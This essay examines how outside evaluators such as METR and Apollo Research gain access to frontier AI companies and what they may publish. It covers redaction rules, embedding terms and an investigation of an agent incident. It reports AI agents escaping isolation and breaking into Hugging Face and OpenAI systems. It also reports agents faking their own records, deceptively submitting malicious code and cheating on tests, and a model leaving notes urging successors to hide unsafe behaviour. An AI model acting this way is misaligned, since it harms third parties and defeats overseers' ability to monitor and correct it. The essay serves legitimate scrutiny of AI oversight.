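The four companies gave METR access to their internal models and non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), an update for its supporters, this included private reports of incidents in which agents had misbehaved and information about how the models were built. The companies also said that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

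METR could not verify all of this itself, but it did not rely on the companies alone. It used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges. It also used public information about how well AI performs in ordinary use.

Once the private reports were done and each company had approved the facts METR could disclose, METR combined those facts with its own findings and public sources in a report of more than 300 pages on the whole industry. The companies could comment on a courtesy draft but could not veto the report.

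Under this arrangement, companies could stop METR from publishing facts they had shared with it, but they did not control its conclusions. Suppose a company had told METR that it monitored only half of its agents' work, and then refused to let METR publish the figure. METR could still have concluded that monitoring in the industry had serious gaps, and told readers that the conclusion depended on evidence they could not see.

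### The price of cooperation

METR thanked the companies for taking part, and in a footnote to that sentence it described what it had conceded to keep good relations with them.

The largest concession let a company leave for any reason, without the public knowing, any time before it approved the use of its non-public information. According to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, that approval came after the private reports, so a company could read what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

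Suppose five companies had joined, and one had left after reading that its monitoring was poor. METR's report would still have been accurate about the remaining four, but readers who took it to represent the industry would have been too optimistic. They would not have known that a fifth company had taken part. They would not have learned this from METR's statement that it knew of no further important redactions, because that statement covered only the companies still participating.

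There is no evidence that any company left. METR could reassure readers by announcing after an exercise that everyone had stayed, but this would create the same problem as denying access. If it announced this once and said nothing after the next exercise, people would conclude that someone had left.

Letting companies leave silently probably made it easier for them to join. METR was asking them to try a process with no established template before anyone knew what it would find. A company that left late would also have received a private report it could act on. That might have made the company safer, even though the public would have gained nothing directly.

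METR's second concession was to set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. The companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this judgment was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark the gaps in the text.

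Such details may not change an expert's conclusion, but they can affect whether a reader believes it. METR was more specific about what it redacted from its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5. In a reply to a reader on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato of METR listed further details of an assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions. METR had more editorial freedom in 2026, but readers of the industry report did not get such a list for every company.

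METR also left out some unflattering claims, which it says were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. A careful editor would cut such claims anyway, but METR mentions applying this test only to unflattering ones. If it kept similarly weak, marginal compliments, the report would lean slightly towards the companies even though every sentence in it was defensible.

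Finally, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on either capabilities or safety.

One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is broadly true when participation is voluntary, since METR could not have written this report without access, while the companies could have carried on without the report. But developers also gain something from an outside assessment, as Anthropic's response to METR's next exercise showed.

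METR deserves credit for publishing these concessions, which outsiders would have struggled to discover, but it was less forthcoming with its supporters. The METR update calls the report the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date, and says that METR could put limits on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed. METR may well be right that it had seen more than any previous evaluator. But the update does not mention silent exit or the high bar for contesting redactions, so a supporter who read only the update would not learn how much control the companies had kept.

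### What changed in the next exercise

In May, METR tentatively planned to run a similar process late in the year. The second exercise it now lists, a study of Anthropic from August to October, was quite different.

| | February to March 2026 | August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Subject | Whether AI agents inside the companies could start rogue deployments | How much AI was accelerating AI research |
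| What a company could redact | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information in the report |
| What METR told readers about redactions | Noted those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | Described the important evidence it could and could not discuss |
| Effect on the evidence | No other important redactions, in METR's judgement | Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence |

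According to the redaction statement reproduced by uncutnews.ch, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material. This prevents a company from concealing that it made redactions, but the public still doesn't see the redacted evidence. METR also said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

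Those redactions mattered more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the removed material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that members of METR's team also disagreed with each other, and that the redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. When experts can interpret the same evidence differently, outsiders who see only their conclusion cannot weigh the evidence and reach a different one.

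The redactions also affected which findings readers could examine. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public learned that METR had seen no significant obstacle to further acceleration but could not follow the reasoning. Readers could, however, see a productivity figure from informal polls and interviews. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Such self-estimates are weak evidence, but they are easy to remember and repeat.

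Anthropic also used codenames. METR's report refers to unreleased systems as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says when Anthropic finished training each one. METR's researchers told the Indian Express that Anthropic had given them these names and, as they understood it, used different ones internally. The public therefore learned that the models existed, but not the names that might connect them to a leaked document or an employee's remark.

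Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is serious, but outsiders can't test it. The details that best explain the acceleration may also be the most useful to competitors.

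METR has begun to set out its terms more publicly, and its front page links to its current principles for working with AI companies. METR says these apply to projects that the public might rely on to understand risks, so its private research could have different terms. METR has also publicly proposed that developers let it study internal incidents and whether training might hide worse ones, whether agents could cause serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up progress.

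A published proposal gives every developer the same starting point and lets outsiders compare it with what METR eventually obtains. It is also a step towards the clearer disclosure standards that METR called for in May. In the August to October exercise, Anthropic could remove anything not already public. The embedded arrangement that Anthropic announced in October has narrower grounds for redaction, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA.

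### Whether restraint is neutrality

METR does not claim to be neutral about AI risk. It says that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and it describes its mission as publishing evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. METR is restrained mainly in judging particular companies, especially when it has private information about them.

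The best argument for this restraint is that METR knows more about some companies than others. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed METR's March 2026 test of the company's monitoring separately from the risk assessment, and METR included some of the findings in its industry report. METR did not publish a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring until October. A ranking in May would have made Anthropic look worse because it had let METR test its monitoring.

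Newspapers can have this effect even when the evaluator avoids comparisons. ETV Bharat's headline about the November report contrasted Anthropic's rapid acceleration with calls to slow AI down, including one from Anthropic's own chief executive. Companies that had not allowed such a study did not get that headline, and a developer that sees openness punished this way has a reason to offer less next time.

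This argument is weaker when the evaluator has run the same test on several companies' models. METR's policy lets staff compare developers using published results of that kind. Comparing similar private results would also be fair, so if METR had such results and avoided comparing them, the reason would have to be confidentiality or the wish to keep good relations.

Restraint can also help the company that performs worst. METR told its supporters that the monitoring systems it studied varied in quality. Suppose one company checks 95% of what its agents do and another checks 40%. If an evaluator reports only that coverage varies, the careless company avoids criticism and the careful one gets no credit. Customers, employees and governments don't know which company to pressure. Anonymising a bad result has a similar effect, since suspicion falls equally on everyone who took part.

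An evaluator's silence can also look like approval. McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" to form its conclusions, that many of them matched his own, and that the work illustrated why evaluators were a good idea. METR's conclusion was alarming, but its involvement still helped Anthropic show that it was open to scrutiny. According to Chan and Huamani, the report came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A doubling in the pace of improvement might please an investor and worry a regulator, and METR could not control how people interpreted its words, however carefully it chose them.

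METR therefore comes closer to treating the companies that cooperate with it evenly than to being neutral between those companies and the public. It let participants exit silently, contested few redactions and avoided comparisons, all of which benefited the participants but left the public with less information. That may have been a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, since the likely alternative was a report based on much less evidence.

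Evaluators could avoid some of these drawbacks. An evaluator could apply the same standard of proof to praise and criticism, and list the broad categories of material each company removed, as Sato did for GPT-5. It could also publish the same set of questions for every company and mark the ones a company would not let it answer. None of this would require ranking companies or revealing trade secrets. It would be harder to stop companies from withdrawing quietly. Naming the participants at the start would make a withdrawal noticeable, but a nervous company might then refuse to join.

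## What may an evaluator see and publish, and who decides?

METR holds back in public partly by choice, but contracts limit what any evaluator can say. Outsiders seldom see these contracts. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, which show the kind of terms evaluators accepted in the year before some of them began working inside the companies.

### OpenAI's 2025 contract terms

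These terms make almost everything an evaluator learns confidential, including any information about OpenAI's business, technology or research that it obtains through the work. They also cover whatever the evaluator produces and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator would need permission to tell readers what it had signed.

An evaluator may publish its results as non-commercial research, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to disclose anything confidential. It must also submit the whole publication for written approval, even if nothing in it is confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the clause it published doesn't limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline, so in principle OpenAI could refuse a report because it disliked the findings, or not reply.

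The outputs of unreleased models are confidential too, and so is anything the evaluator discovers by using those models. A model counts as unreleased if it is not public on the date the evaluator proposes to publish. An evaluator that tested a model in July could write more freely about it in September if OpenAI had released it in August. But the rule applies to each version separately, and a developer may go on training a model after the outside tests. If the evaluator tested a snapshot that OpenAI never released, its results stay confidential even though millions of people may be using a very similar version.

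One of the excerpts is less strict and probably comes from a different contract, since it uses other names for the parties. Its confidentiality terms expire after two years, except for trade secrets. Researchers may publish non-commercial findings about generally available versions. They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. None of the excerpts has an exception for a danger the public urgently needs to know about.

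OpenAI still used its right of approval in June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. It also updated its answers to METR's questionnaire from the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR (2026) opened its summary by noting that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. Lawyers can check a draft for trade secrets, but communications staff are also responsible for the company's image. There is no sign that the review changed a finding, but readers can't rule it out.

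Only a month earlier, METR had published the *Frontier Risk Report* without needing OpenAI's approval. Because METR worked with OpenAI under very different terms on different projects, readers have to check the terms of each report.

### The September pledges and the October talks

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to bringing evaluators inside the company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

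OpenAI also said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that companies should be able to protect sensitive information. These conditions are sensible but left most of the practical questions open.

Citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two sources said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

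The companies worried that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival, which is a reasonable fear when a few organisations work with all the large developers. One measure under discussion was to have the company's employees watch the embedded team at work. That might catch someone copying a file, but it would also show the company what the evaluators were looking for, and few employees would speak frankly to evaluators while a colleague monitored the conversation.

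Another option was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets and interfere less with the work, although evaluators learn a good deal by comparing companies. METR has since made embedding agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such bar can apply only to individuals or teams, not the whole organisation.

Anthropic told Reuters that "seeking significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose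 whether it had made major redactions.

Neither reply really contradicts the Reuters account. Anthropic was describing its current conversations, which may have changed since 5 October, and it confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers. How much OpenAI can remove as confidential depends on how it defines the word, and the definition in its 2025 contracts covers nearly everything an evaluator learns. With a definition that broad, a company could give up its veto over a report and still cut most of the evidence.

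Evaluators were making their own demands, and more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its new arrangements the next day.

### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic now sorts outside evaluators into three levels, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and other press accounts describe:

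- At the first level, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation with whatever access Anthropic chooses to give, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- At the second, it receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them in public.
- At the third, it has similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee.

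METR is the only evaluator at the third level. Its six staff have company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR's staff as they would to a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make models pursue the aims their developers intend.

Customer data, legally privileged material and Anthropic's model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. But according to Clubic, the company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them.

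METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

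The press accounts disagree about what those categories are. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists customer data, privileged material and architecture as the grounds for redaction. Infobae, Clubic and Reuters say METR doesn't normally see any of the three. If so, there would be little in those categories to redact, and the real list may well include other subjects. It might include the details of computing power and training that Anthropic treats as commercial secrets. Those details are also among the most useful for judging how dangerous a model may be and how fast the next one will improve.

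METR's reports will eventually show how narrow the categories are. Its November study of AI-accelerated research can't show this because it ran under the older, broader rule. After the announcement, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it did not indicate in its list of posts whether the new terms covered them.

Anthropic decides who moves up a level. New partners have less access and fewer rights until the company is satisfied that they can keep secrets and do the work. SecureBio is at the first level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

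A trial period makes sense for security, since a new evaluator might carelessly leak something dangerous. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic judges its conduct, approves its report and decides whether to promote it. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its review, but someone who read only the approved version would find it hard to tell.

Anthropic says that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator at the first level lacks that freedom by design. Its work may still be useful to Anthropic, but the company's standard implies that the public should give that work less weight.

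Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, which has a wider commercial relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic has begun talks with Hugging Face and others as well. The published accounts don't give a level for these organisations, but Anthropic told Reuters that its partnerships with organisations other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

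### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI instead announced separate pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Each pilot has its own subject, and OpenAI provides the access it thinks that subject requires.

Apollo Research has the most detailed public terms. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them or their successors under control. OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

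Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see selected models, including unreleased ones and snapshots saved during training, along with relevant code, training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

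OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but again may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It has also secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

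An extra rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish information based on these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that and explain how the missing attestation limits its conclusions.

METR's pilot concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR can sample snapshots of the model, transcripts of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. It sets its own priorities within those limits. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, broader than the one METR published in October, but have not settled its scope.

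Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in a model's training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to thezvi. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would get broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

Goodfire studies how models work internally and will use its methods to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience in its post. thezvi compared the arrangement to contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Much of this pilot looks more like the technical help that the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than like an outside check.

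The table compares the terms of the two arrangements with the most detailed public descriptions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert human control |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, for agreed claims and periods |
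| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Material that is infeasible to share, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property |
| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with a colleague | OpenAI selects interviewees, and Apollo can suggest names |
| Publishing what employees say | No separate attestation rule reported | Requires OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
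| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

### One unfavourable finding under three sets of terms

Suppose a developer says publicly that it monitors everything its newest, unreleased model does inside the company. An evaluator searching the logs finds that the model twice deleted records of its own actions. An engineer then mentions that the company had switched off the monitoring for two weeks to free up computing power, so nobody knows what else the model did in that time.

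The evaluator can prove the deletions from the logs, but it has only the engineer's word for the gap in monitoring. The gap may be the more serious problem because it makes the developer's public statement false.

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, an evaluator testing the model remotely would probably never have seen the logs or met the engineer. If it had learned about the deletions and the gap, both would be confidential, the deletions because they came from an unreleased model and the gap because it is information about OpenAI's technology. The evaluator would submit its draft to OpenAI, and the public would learn only what OpenAI approved, which might be everything or nothing. If OpenAI refused, the evaluator would also need permission to publish a note about the refusal.

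Releasing the model later would help only a little. The evaluator might get the public version to delete records in the same way, and the looser 2025 excerpt would let the evaluator publish that result. But no experiment on the public version could show that the company had turned off its monitors months earlier.

At Anthropic's highest level, the engineer could tell METR about the gap just as he would tell a colleague. METR could then look for it in the internal records and ask the people who ran the monitoring. It could publish both facts, since it may report on incidents and company practices. A two-week gap in monitoring is not customer data or model architecture, though Anthropic might have grounds to remove technical details, such as how the monitor works. METR could tell readers if it thought a cut went too far.

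If Anthropic's lawyers had investigated the gap, however, legal privilege might prevent METR from seeing their report or the messages in which employees explained themselves to the lawyers. METR could still use the ordinary logs, if they showed enough. How much the public learned would then depend partly on whether the company had handled the matter as an engineering fault or a legal one.

Under Apollo's terms, the result depends first on whether OpenAI has approved the engineer as an interviewee. If it hasn't, Apollo has to involve the company before discussing the matter with him in any depth, and he may then decide to say no more. If it has, Apollo can hear the full story but can't publish it based on his account alone.

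Apollo could try to confirm the gap from the monitoring records. That would work if OpenAI had agreed to let it examine the records for that model and those two weeks. Otherwise Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirmed the gap, Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain that it could not establish whether the monitoring had been complete.

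So the public would probably learn that the model had deleted records, though perhaps without seeing some of the evidence. Readers might not learn about the two-week gap, and might be warned only that an important question remained open. That warning is much better than silence, and an attentive journalist or regulator could follow it up. But readers could not tell whether the company was hiding a gap or had refused to attest for some harmless reason.

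The attestation rule sensibly guards against employees' mistakes. The engineer, for example, may not know that another monitoring system was running during those two weeks, and the company would catch this if it had a chance to respond. But OpenAI could respond to a courtesy draft, like the one METR sent out for its *Frontier Risk Report*, without having control over publication.

A request for attestation may also reveal the source. If only three of the approved interviewees knew about the gap, OpenAI could guess that one of them had mentioned it. Apollo could hide this by requesting many attestations, most of them routine, just as METR staff decline to comment on any company in order to protect one. A cautious employee might still prefer to say nothing.

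### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The pilots don't provide the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. According to an NPR report, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Most jobs would be hard to do without Slack and with only approved colleagues to talk to. Von Arx argued that talking to employees matters because they "help you find your blind spots".

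Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of an evaluator's team. This gives the company some influence over which people evaluate it, as well as which organisations.

thezvi welcomed the pilots as useful work by credible partners, but pointed out that none of the four examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR at Anthropic can report on exactly that. The difference is probably more important than the missing Slack account, because a company can have well-behaved models in the runs it selects and still break its own rules elsewhere.

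According to thezvi, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October all saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to, when Altman had already promised much more. He said nobody had a good answer. All three are in dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about their view of its motives, but their comparison of the pledge with the pilots rests mainly on terms that OpenAI and Apollo have published.

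OpenAI's post supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, the company acknowledges that METR's pilot is less expansive than the alignment assessment METR had proposed, which would have surveyed misalignment broadly. Ideally, METR wanted the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, but it got access to one very large training run.

OpenAI argues that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens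 AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list of these resources, which includes source code, training data and monitoring systems.

There is a good case for scoped access when the question is specific. An evaluator checking whether a training run rewarded cheating needs the records of that run much more than it needs the company's internal chat. With a defined task, a small team can also realistically finish, and can tell early whether the company has handed over what it promised. Scoped access also reduces the risk of secrets leaking, because outsiders can enter fewer systems.

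Scoped access is much less effective for finding problems nobody has thought of, because the company and the evaluator agree on the scope before the work begins, based on what they already suspect. In the invented case, the evaluator learned of the monitoring gap from a chance remark. A list of approved interviewees tends to prevent that kind of discovery.

Limits on access can matter a lot when Apollo checks the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use. One clear attempt would disprove the claim, but Apollo would need to have looked almost everywhere to support it. If OpenAI shows it only selected models over selected periods, a bad finding would still be convincing, but a clean result would cover only what Apollo saw. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published six weeks before the pilot, argued that checking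 such claims takes persistent and deep access. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale have raised the same concern about the pilot, warning that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding.

OpenAI's argument that trust has to grow gradually is weaker because Apollo and METR were not new partners. Apollo had already worked with OpenAI on testing its methods for preventing scheming, and METR had been evaluating OpenAI's models since GPT-4. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access after a year of reviewing risk reports.

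OpenAI also presented the pilots as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could hire an auditor without giving any outsider the access an employee has, so OpenAI may be able to meet the accord while falling short of Altman's pledge.

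### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to notice dangerous behaviour before it harms the public.

The comparison explains well why evaluators need to be inside the company, but it explains less well why outsiders should trust the result. A bank doesn't choose its regulator or decide which examiners should get more access, and it cannot end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings. Anthropic, by contrast, designed its scheme, selected METR and takes part voluntarily.

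A bank examiner also reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change. METR has no such backing, so its influence comes mainly from what it can publish. The redaction categories therefore matter far more for METR than they would for an examiner, who can show the regulator the full evidence.

Scale is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure, he wrote, whereas six people with an employee's access will face the same large volume of documents as an employee and spend much of their time keeping up. Krell's firm sells security services, and he offered no figures, but he is right that full access is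 worth less if evaluators don't have time to read the documents.

Rotation matters because evaluators who work alongside a developer's safety team for a long time may grow too close to it. Even if everyone acts in good faith, evaluators may start to share the team's assumptions, accept its explanations too readily, or hesitate to embarrass people who have been generous with their time. But closeness also makes embedding useful, since employees are more likely to mention a problem to someone they know.

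Anthropic's arrangement may make it harder to correct an embedded team that has become too sympathetic to the company. To protect Anthropic's secrets, METR's team works in isolation, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. A colleague at METR would be well placed to notice the problem, but can't see the evidence needed to challenge the team's judgement. Regularly replacing some of the team's six members would bring in people with a new perspective and the same access. It would also mean sharing Anthropic's secrets with more people, and each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

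Apollo's team has less opportunity to grow close to anyone at OpenAI, because its pilot ends after four months and OpenAI controls whom it meets. But the team will also have less time to learn which questions to ask, and it may have to leave just as employees begin to trust it.

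## Can an evaluator investigate an incident at a company that can refuse it entry?

Anthropic and OpenAI set the terms for their embedded evaluators before the work began. After an incident there is less time to negotiate, and the evaluator has to ask the company whose systems caused the harm to let it in.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to message each other, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. By the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

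### The invitation

METR had no power to demand entry. On 28 July it published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. It reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day, and its team started work on the company's premises that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR.

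METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. This was a fair question, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to attack in the intended way, and METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the answer could also shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

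The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into other systems, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR could not investigate either. It could describe how the agents behaved during the attack, but it could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack or noticed it sooner.

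### Six days and the missing transcripts

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The team began with a partial copy of the agents' messages and about 80 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, of what agents did and how they reasoned. When the team asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and all the messages, but the messages arrived late on the last day. METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

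On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a list of the data it would need to be more confident that it had seen all the relevant activity. METR offered to go ahead without the data if its report could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option because collecting all the data would have taken much longer, and invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

During that visit, METR's team tested how complete its transcripts were. It picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. Its transcripts included the agents behind only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then ran a larger test and estimated that METR had about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time METR traced 93 of 100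 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agent behind another six.

The team learned only on the last visit that some agents had managed to fake parts of their own records, so a report based on the earlier data would probably have missed it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained fakes, though all the fakes METR found were small tests.

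METR could not make OpenAI hand over the missing transcripts and could only warn readers that they were missing. METR says OpenAI made its last invitation in order to address that limitation. A company has a reason to respond to such a warning if it wants people to believe the report, but one that only wants to say it invited an outsider could leave the warning in.

At the end, most transcripts still lacked small pieces of activity, and the team had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the attackers. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. To judge whether each transcript was complete, METR relied partly on OpenAI's attestation that nobody had redacted it, though METR saw no sign of redaction.

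### AI agents as investigators

Three people could not read this material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). They had AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and checked what they could by hand. METR says it had to defer substantially to the agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages.

The agents made mistakes that took the team some time to notice. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an attacking agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. METR warned that its report might therefore be too charitable to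 the attackers, or might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. METR did not catch the model lying about the evidence, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict, but would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

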